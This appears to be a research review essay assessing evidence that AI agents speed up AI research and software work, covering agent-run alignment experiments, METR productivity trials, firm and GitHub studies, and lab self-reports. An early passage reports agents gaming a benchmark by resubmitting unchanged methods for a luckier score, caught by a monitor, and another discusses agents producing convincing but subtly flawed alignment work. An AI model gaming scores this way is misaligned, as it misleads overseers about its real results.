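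The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the unwanted behaviour in longer simulated conversations in almost every case. These results make it unlikely that the agents had found methods that work only on the benchmarks they used.

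For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the experiments, while the researchers earned $150.

Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. That is a severe handicap under the scoring rule, which gives zero to an idea that works on three benchmarks but not on a fourth. An agent that sees such a result can repair the method in the next round. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for side effects, so the agents only had to beat a score of zero.

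The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods differed only by random noise, the highest score would average about 2.6 standard deviations above their true level. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. The reported results include none of the flagged methods.

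In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, it scored 65% on simulated conversations covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is close to what the narrower sense of "transformative" requires of agents, because the model was a real commercial product. But Anthropic's training has to prevent many more problems than these ten, so the agent did a much smaller job.

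### Does quick feedback explain the difference?

Opus 4.8 fixed alignment failures, barely improved the NanoGPT record and wrote two papers that the reviewers rejected. Since the model was the same, the differences in its results must come mostly from the tasks and how the researchers set them up.

Feedback is the most obvious explanation for the different results. In the alignment study, an agent learned how well a method worked soon after half an hour of training, and could compare it with everything the other agents had tried. In the shadow evaluation, there was no score for judging whether a hypothesis was worth another two days of work. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found a similar difference inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, agents there completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker when the work required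 strategic judgment.

The speed of feedback limits how many attempts an agent can make. Five agents testing 150 methods would need 30 rounds of experiments, which would take 90 days if each experiment took three days. Chen and colleagues raise this concern because the more serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on something for days. Running more experiments at once would shorten the wait but require more computing power.

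Opus 4.8 gained only 1.5% on NanoGPT, even though training takes under two minutes and the result is a single number. Quick feedback wasn't enough for large gains, probably because volunteers had already made dozens of improvements and few easy ones were left. The small models in the alignment study had more obvious room for improvement. Results inside OpenAI don't neatly follow the speed of feedback either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' unaided success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

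The agent also has to be able to use the feedback. The agents in the shadow evaluation quickly got plenty of reviews, but the reviews listed fatal flaws next to minor ones, and the agents treated both as about equally important. A benchmark score is easier to act on, because an agent can keep whichever of two methods scores higher without understanding why.

People had also made the most important choices in the alignment study before the agents started. They chose the ten failures, found and validated several benchmarks for each, and ruled out methods with side effects. Having several benchmarks mattered because when agents worked on only one, the improvement didn't carry over to others. The agents mostly varied known techniques. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. Starting an agent from a human idea made no difference to its performance, so people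 seem to have contributed more by deciding what to measure than by suggesting methods.

If people could turn every research question into a score, agents might soon automate most research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why scoring may fail for the questions that matter most in AI safety. Some alignment research tasks are hard to supervise, and agents could produce convincing work on them with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents catch. A score based on human approval would then reward those errors along with the good work, and developers would wrongly believe that their next model was safe.

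None of these trials compared fast and slow feedback on the same research question, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. In the closest test, Chen and colleagues stopped the five agents from seeing one another's results on sycophancy. The share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but each condition was run only once.

How much agents like these could accelerate research depends largely on how much of AI development resembles the alignment study. They could greatly speed up a laboratory that gets most of its progress from improving known scores. If progress depends more on choosing new directions, the shadow evaluation is a better guide to their effect. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on each kind of work.

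## Trials and field studies of people at work

The trials of open-ended research mostly tested agents working alone. In ordinary jobs, people usually stay in charge of a task and hand parts of it to an agent. The important question is then whether they finish the whole job sooner, which benchmarks don't measure. Suppose an agent takes five minutes to write code that would take a programmer an hour. If the programmer also spends 10 minutes explaining the task, 20 reading the result and 35 bringing it up to the project's standards, the job takes 70 minutes. That is 10 minutes longer than without the agent, even if the agent's code would have passed a benchmark's tests.

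A randomised trial measures all of those minutes. The experimenter takes real tasks, randomly decides for each whether the worker may use AI, and compares the average time from start to finish. Random assignment should make the tasks in the two groups about equally hard, so a large enough difference in time must come from the AI.

### Believed and measured speed

The largest early trials tested tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company, with 4,867 developers in total. Developers with the tool completed about 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Task counts can also mislead, because a developer who splits one job into two completes more tasks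 without doing more work.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by defining every task before randomly assigning whether AI was allowed. The METR trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects had high standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own hours, including any revisions after a colleague's review, and usually recorded their screens.

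Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%.

The slowdown is a dated result, from models that are now several generations old and people who knew their code so well that they were hard to help. The participants' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because much of the evidence for large gains comes from asking people how much faster they are. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4x and 2x depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps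 because they knew about the earlier trial. Looking back, respondents thought AI had already increased the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025, when Becker and colleagues' trial was measuring a slowdown in other people.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the newcomers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

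METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting problems that would take AI two hours and him 20.

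If developers withhold even a few tasks from a trial, it can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The total saving is 22%, but if the developer withholds those two tasks, the measured saving is 5%. METR thinks the actual bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, although the missing developers probably included the heaviest users of AI.

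Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long either job had taken. Developers did not finish some of the tasks assigned to the group without AI, and one developer completed none of them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration" among software developers, but the original post calls the data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change. I'd go with the post, because although the refusals suggest that developers find the tools valuable, the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them.

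One alternative METR listed was to give people fixed tasks, as it did in the pilot comparing Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. That makes it harder for participants to hold work back, but they are no longer doing their own work, which was the main advantage of the first trial.

### When delegation saves time

The cost comparison from the voting study also works in hours, and it shows how a capable tool can slow people down. If a task takes a person *h* hours, the agent's success rate is *p*, and prompting and checking take *c* hours, delegating takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*h* hours on average, as long as the person catches and redoes every failure. This saves time only when

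*c* < *p* × *h*.

If an agent succeeds 46% of the time, a rate that also appears in the laboratories' own records, delegating a three-hour task to it saves time when checking takes less than about 1 hour 23 minutes. So an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth using. Delegating is more likely to save time if the person can repair a failed attempt instead of starting again, and less likely if they have to wait for the agent.

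The person also has to know roughly what *p* is. Suppose a two-hour task needs an hour of prompting and checking, and the developer does it by hand if the agent fails. A developer who thinks the agent succeeds 70% of the time expects to spend 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 hours, a saving of 20%. If the true rate is 31%, the developer spends 2.38 hours on average, 19% more than doing it by hand from the start. I chose these numbers to match METR's first trial, so they don't explain its result, but they show that overestimating an agent is enough to produce a similar one.

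When errors are silent, the assumption that the person catches every failure no longer holds. Suppose the checker misses one failure in five on the three-hour task. Of every 100 tasks, 46 succeed, the checker catches 43 failures, and 11 wrong results get through, so nearly one in five accepted results is wrong. Measured only by hours worked, though, delegation looks better than if every failure were caught, because nobody spends three hours redoing each task that the checker wrongly accepted. The limit on checking time appears to rise from 1 hour 23 minutes to 1 hour 42 minutes.

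If each missed error eventually loses ten hours, the limit on checking time falls to 37 minutes. If each loses more than about 16 hours, delegation loses time even when checking takes none. The time lost depends on the error. It may be zero for a wrong number in a slide that nobody uses, and could be far more than 16 hours for a wrong dose in a clinical trial.

How many errors a checker misses depends on the work and the person. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 analysts who checked analyses made by AI. Those comfortable with code read the code, while others relied on plain-language explanations or went back to the original data.

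### A company that doubled its pull requests

The trials timed individual tasks, while *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a whole company for 28 months, from January 2024 to April 2026. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business-software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The firm did not limit spending on commercial AI tools.

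Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level. Not all of this was due to AI, since output also changed for reasons that affected everyone. To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46.

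The estimated effect depends a lot on the method. A simpler version of the comparison, which averages over all the months after adoption, gives 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet started using AI give 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these two methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and the early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues before they started.

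Engineers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers were active about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The number of pull requests at the firm grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The number that no person reviewed therefore rose roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). People also looked less closely, as the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

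This apparently did no immediate damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, though the share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. These measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that is hard to maintain. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites more worrying records from the company Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers, in which time spent on code review, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output.

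In the delegation formula, the firm reduced *c* by checking less. This is a real saving if AI reviewers catch most of what people would have caught. Otherwise, part of the speed-up is work the firm has put off. He and colleagues don't know how much the added code was worth to the business, and they think their result is closer to an upper limit than to what a typical firm should expect.

### From code to finished software

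An increase in pull requests benefits customers only if it leads to more or better products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured each stage of production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who was similarly active a year earlier and never adopted it. The earlier year matters because a comparison group from the same year would probably include some of the many people who now use AI privately.

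The researchers studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own and submit a finished change. The table shows their estimates for all three together, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves with a short description, and a release is a version of the software published for others to use.

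| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

A 180% increase in commits thus came with a 30% increase in releases. These totals add up separate estimates, one from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others from people who adopted agents in 2025, so they don't describe one group that adopted all three. The figure for releases is the least certain. It comes from a much smaller sample, because most developers had published no releases in the weeks before adoption. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code but hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex.

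People tend to adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look effective. To measure this effect, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a lasting 23% rise. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 109%, so the timing of adoption can explain only a small part of that increase.

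App store data show a similar pattern for finished products. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, stayed flat or fell on all three stores with usage data. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The researchers take this as evidence that the extra apps aren't serving small groups of users well either. I'm less sure. If the number of apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. New apps may also be competing for a fixed amount of attention. And the data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where many of the gains could be.

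Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and the human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. Doubling the output of one stage raises the next by 43% and the one after that by 25%. Even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%, because people would still have to review and assemble it.

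The model is more an illustration than a measurement, because the researchers chose its two constants to fit the results for autocomplete and assume that people don't move their effort to the stage that needs it. Agents already do better than the model predicts at some later stages, because they can prepare whole pull requests instead of just writing lines of code. If agents also learn to review and test code reliably, the 59% limit will stop applying. Until then, a large increase in code can come with a small increase in useful software.

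### Data analysts

Nobody seems to have run a trial of data analysts as large as the studies of programmers. The two closest studies are small and concern gathering information more than analysing it.

For *DealsFlow* (2026), two analysts assessed 20 start-ups that had applied for venture capital. For each application, one analyst worked by hand and the other used an AI system, and they swapped roles so that each did ten applications each way. The work took 44.7 minutes by hand and 18.9 minutes with the system, not counting the six minutes the system ran by itself. Verifying and correcting the system's report took half of those 18.9 minutes. The study didn't record whether the two analysts reached the same conclusions, so part of the saving could come from errors that nobody caught.

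In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical trial coordinators copied information from trial plans into spreadsheets. They either started from an empty sheet or corrected one that an AI had filled in. Correcting took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 150 for starting from scratch.

Both tasks suit delegation because the checker can compare each entry with a source document. An analyst deciding whether a regression answers the right question has no such document, so *c* in the formula is larger and more errors get through. The savings of 40–58% in these studies are therefore probably a poor guide to the savings in statistical analysis.

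### Better models or more practice

The gain kept growing at the company He and colleagues studied. Developers produced 1.51 times as much three months after adoption, 1.55 times as much after six months and 1.99 times as much after nine. The growth should level off if it came from developers learning to use the tools, but it could continue for as long as the models improve if it came from better models. The company's records can't be used to separate these explanations, because each new model arrived while the company was increasing its use of AI. When the researchers tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

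Demirer and colleagues have better evidence, from an analysis of only those people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. The increase in this group's commits shrank and then stabilised over the following months, but grew sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025. People who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same, showed no such rise. This suggests that better models matter more than practice, although there is less to learn with autocomplete than with an agent.

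Most field studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, rather than one model with another, so they can't show whether models with higher benchmark scores get more work done. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out this limitation and reports that higher scores did not lead to more work, which is hard to reconcile with the jump after Opus 4.5. Predicting output at work from benchmark scores requires that higher scores lead to more output, and the evidence for that is mixed so far.

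Firms also need time to change how they work. In He and colleagues' study, output barely changed when the chief technology officer announced the target, and reaching it took ten months, even with unlimited budgets and willing staff. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Most established firms depend on old code. The researchers compare the delay to the spread of office computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, when firms became more productive only after reorganising their work and training their staff.

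## What the AI laboratories' own records show

The developers in the field studies mostly used tools that anyone could buy, and newer models were often available by the time the results were published. Staff at the AI laboratories get new models before the public does, use them for real research, and spend more on them than most other employers would allow. If agents are speeding up AI research, as the narrower sense of "transformative" requires, the laboratories' own records should be among the first places where the speedup appears.

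These records need careful reading because each company builds the agents, uses them, scores them and chooses which scores to publish. Commercial interests can also lead a company to overstate or understate its progress. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR published a study of its research in November 2026. Evidence that Anthropic's models speed up their own development could attract investors, but it could also alarm regulators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

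### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI has published the most detail, in reports of 6 September and 18 November 2026. For the September report, OpenAI had an agent classify the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents and judge whether the coding agent had succeeded, when it could determine the outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for the November report, according to Naam, so it isn't safe to join the two sets of figures into one series.

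OpenAI reports in the November update that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. By the formula in the previous section, the limit on prompting and checking time doubled for a three-hour task and rose from 47 minutes to just over two hours for a six-hour task, so many more tasks became worth delegating.

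OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction probably explains how OpenAI could announce this despite a 35% success rate on tasks that take a day or less. Over the six months before the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

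Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the measured success rate considerably. If a quarter of all tasks had an uncertain outcome and 46% of the rest succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 60%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common for judgment tasks, because a verifiable task produces a passing test or a finished run.

The success rate also depends heavily on the type of work. The figures below come from OpenAI's November report, with some details from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, while the other rows are narrower tasks.

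| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Analysis is the closest category to the data-analysis benchmarks. Its 58% is almost the same as GPT-5.5's 57% on the Data Agent Benchmark, but the tasks differ so much that this is probably a coincidence. A classifier is also especially likely to miss silent errors in analysis. TechRadar reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of work to correct. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some researchers complained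 of "AI slop" that they had to review closely before scaling it up.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The table shows how large this effect could be. Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs and writing code to run finished models. If monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents didn't improve. OpenAI recorded notable growth in monitoring and technical help between January and August, and agents succeed at both more often than at most other work. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the average. It's unclear whether the published rise overstates or understates the agents' improvement.

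### What the agents are worth, and who has the ideas

Agent use at OpenAI has grown much faster than the success rate. Between May and October, the average amount of agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. At list prices, the median researcher's use cost just over $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Use at the 90th percentile reached $23,000 a day. At peak times, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once.

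These figures measure the inputs to research rather than its output. To estimate the agents' value, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team that breaks even after losing 40% of its people must get about 1.67 times (1/0.6) as much from each person who remains. The choice was hypothetical, however. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

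Changes in how OpenAI's staff seek technical help are evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal channel for technical help also declined, and OpenAI doesn't believe the questions moved to another channel run by people. Agents are evidently taking over much of the troubleshooting.

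Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown as well. That month, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% within a week. Researchers shifted to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline. They evidently had other experiments ready to run, which is some indication that computing power is scarce. If computing power is what limits them, faster coding will mostly increase the number of experiments waiting to run.

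People still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's initial training attributed every core idea they named to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the same day as the November report, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed all the core ideas to people.

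This fits the shadow evaluation, in which agents could do the engineering but chose badly which ideas to pursue. It is weaker evidence, because people may not remember where an idea came from and may prefer to credit themselves. One researcher who thought they were better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention had no confidence that this would last long.

### Google's chart and Anthropic's index

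When Google released Gemini 4 Argon, it published a chart similar to OpenAI's, showing how often agents succeed on internal tasks of different lengths. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Naam calculates from it that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes, which matters for the trend lines in the next section. Because Google also found that agents often fail on fairly short real tasks, OpenAI's low success rates are less likely to come from something peculiar to its own systems or scoring.

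Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A model that consistently overrates Claude's contribution would inflate the share but wouldn't by itself make it rise. A switch to a more generous rater could, as could newer agents describing their own contributions more persuasively. Work also counts as "led" only above a threshold Anthropic chose, so a modest improvement could move a lot of work past it at once.

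OpenAI's success rate and Anthropic's share can't be compared. An agent could lead a quarter of the work and still fail at much of it, or succeed at nearly every task it is given while people lead all the research. Neither figure measures how much agents speed up research. Even if agents do a quarter of the work, the models may improve no faster if progress depends on the other three quarters.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

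METR measured the pace of progress using Anthropic's internal data. Its researchers worked with the data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their study on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's account of what it saw. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors.) The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, spending on agents, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

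METR accepted no payment for the work, though AI companies give it free access to models. Two Anthropic researchers collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the results. According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected a large effect. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering all the evidence, METR judged that in October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised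 if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7x in Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 because it adds data from models that aren't yet public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three of these models, whose training ended between July and October.

The public models alone could also mean that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. A single jump would put Anthropic permanently ahead of its earlier trend, but it wouldn't make the next year's progress faster. thezvi argues that the internal models rule this out, because their scores keep rising at the faster rate. That argument is good if the scores are sound, but people outside Anthropic can't test those models.

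### How METR gets from faster progress to AI

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stresses that this number is very uncertain. METR's public argument relies partly on ruling out another cause. It is confident that training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not start growing faster, which leaves the other inputs to research as possible explanations.

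*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, explains why this is a strong clue. METR would have found a clear acceleration surprising, because research has diminishing returns and much of the progress depends on more computing power. Something else would probably have had to grow remarkably fast to cause it.

Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growth in training compute and half from better methods. If compute's contribution stays the same while total progress doubles, the contribution from better methods has to triple (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Hiring alone could hardly do that within a year if each additional researcher contributes less than the one before. The use of agents grew enormously over the same period, so it is a natural candidate for the cause.

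An argument by elimination works only if the other candidates are too small. Growth in training compute is one candidate, but a laboratory also needs computing power for experiments, data and good human ideas. METR had information on many of these, but readers can't compare their sizes from the public report.

METR's second line of evidence is a set of informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. Those who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

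METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

Still, the 12x and 2x figures are compatible. If AI made 55% of the research cycle 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole cycle would run about twice as fast (1/(0.45 + 0.55/12)). This compatibility doesn't show that the self-reports are accurate, and very different numbers would also give a factor of two.

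Thomas Kwa tries to infer how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers from the amount of code the company produces. As in the research cycle described earlier, if coding takes half the working day, even instant coding can at most double a person's output. A much larger increase would suggest that the other work has sped up too, or that people can partly do without it. A reader objected that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas but doesn't make good ideas more common, so much of the added code could be worth little. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

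METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since, so the 80% is an estimate for October 2026, not for the whole year of faster growth. For Claude Mythos, Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. METR also heard that AI mainly helps human researchers and rarely makes important contributions on its own, though METR saw signs that this may soon change.

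The narrower sense of "transformative" counts only the acceleration that comes from AI use. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI use alone gives a factor of about 1.8x (1 + 0.8 × 1), just short of the 2x threshold. If the total is 1.3x, AI gives about 1.24x, and if it is 3x, AI gives 2.6x. The evidence is compatible with Anthropic being well past the threshold or far below it. The acceleration also has to last to count as transformative, and the faster growth is only about a year old.

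### What Anthropic blacked out

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could still freely publish its overall conclusions and state whether they depended on redacted information. The conclusions did depend on redacted information, which included most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

A reader can see the 1.9x, its interval and METR's general reasoning, but can't follow the step from the internal data to the 80%. The evidence about bottlenecks is also missing. METR saw no evidence of major limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The missing analysis is therefore particularly important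 for anyone who wants to extend the trend.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Naam calls it irresponsible to withhold the most compelling evidence for such a consequential claim. Both have a point, because the details that would best explain the speed-up would also help a competitor most.

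Even full publication wouldn't have settled the matter. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it.

### Other reasons for faster progress

The simplest rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. A company that starts behind the frontier can advance faster than the leader because others have already shown which approaches work. Naam attributes much of the acceleration in the public record to this. METR lists a related limitation, that the company's growth may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make an ordinary later rate look fast. If catching up were the main cause, however, growth should slow as Anthropic reaches the frontier. uncutnews.ch's translation mentions evidence against this explanation, that some growth rates have recently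 increased further, but it doesn't specify which rates or by how much.

Another possible explanation is that spending and other inputs have grown faster. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, find that this appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their result is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can spend more on experiments, data, salaries and running its agents while training compute keeps growing at the same pace.

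The two explanations also overlap. When a laboratory pays to run more agents, an economist may count the spending as a growing input, while METR counts the resulting progress as a contribution from AI. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI. To separate the explanations, someone would need to know what the same money would have achieved without agents.

The benchmarks may also exaggerate the change. AECI mostly measures verifiable tasks, at which agents have improved fastest. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's index, which depends more on mathematics at the upper end. Anthropic's rate of progress on AECI could therefore have doubled while its models improved less quickly at choosing research questions. But METR reports that AECI has sometimes understated growth in the models'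 real-world impact.

If agents are the main cause, OpenAI should be speeding up too, because its researchers also use them heavily. OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index. That is only about 1.17 times the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the frontier since late 2024, far below Anthropic's ratio of 1.9. We would expect this difference if Anthropic had mostly been catching up with companies that were already ahead.

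The comparison is rough, because the two rates cover overlapping periods and come from different sets of models. An average since August 2025 also includes many months before OpenAI's agents did much work. The agents' total running time exceeded the researchers' working time only from June 2026. If progress continued at 14 points a year for the first ten months, an average of 16.4 would require about 21 points a year over the next five. The average is therefore consistent with a recent speed-up of about 1.5x.

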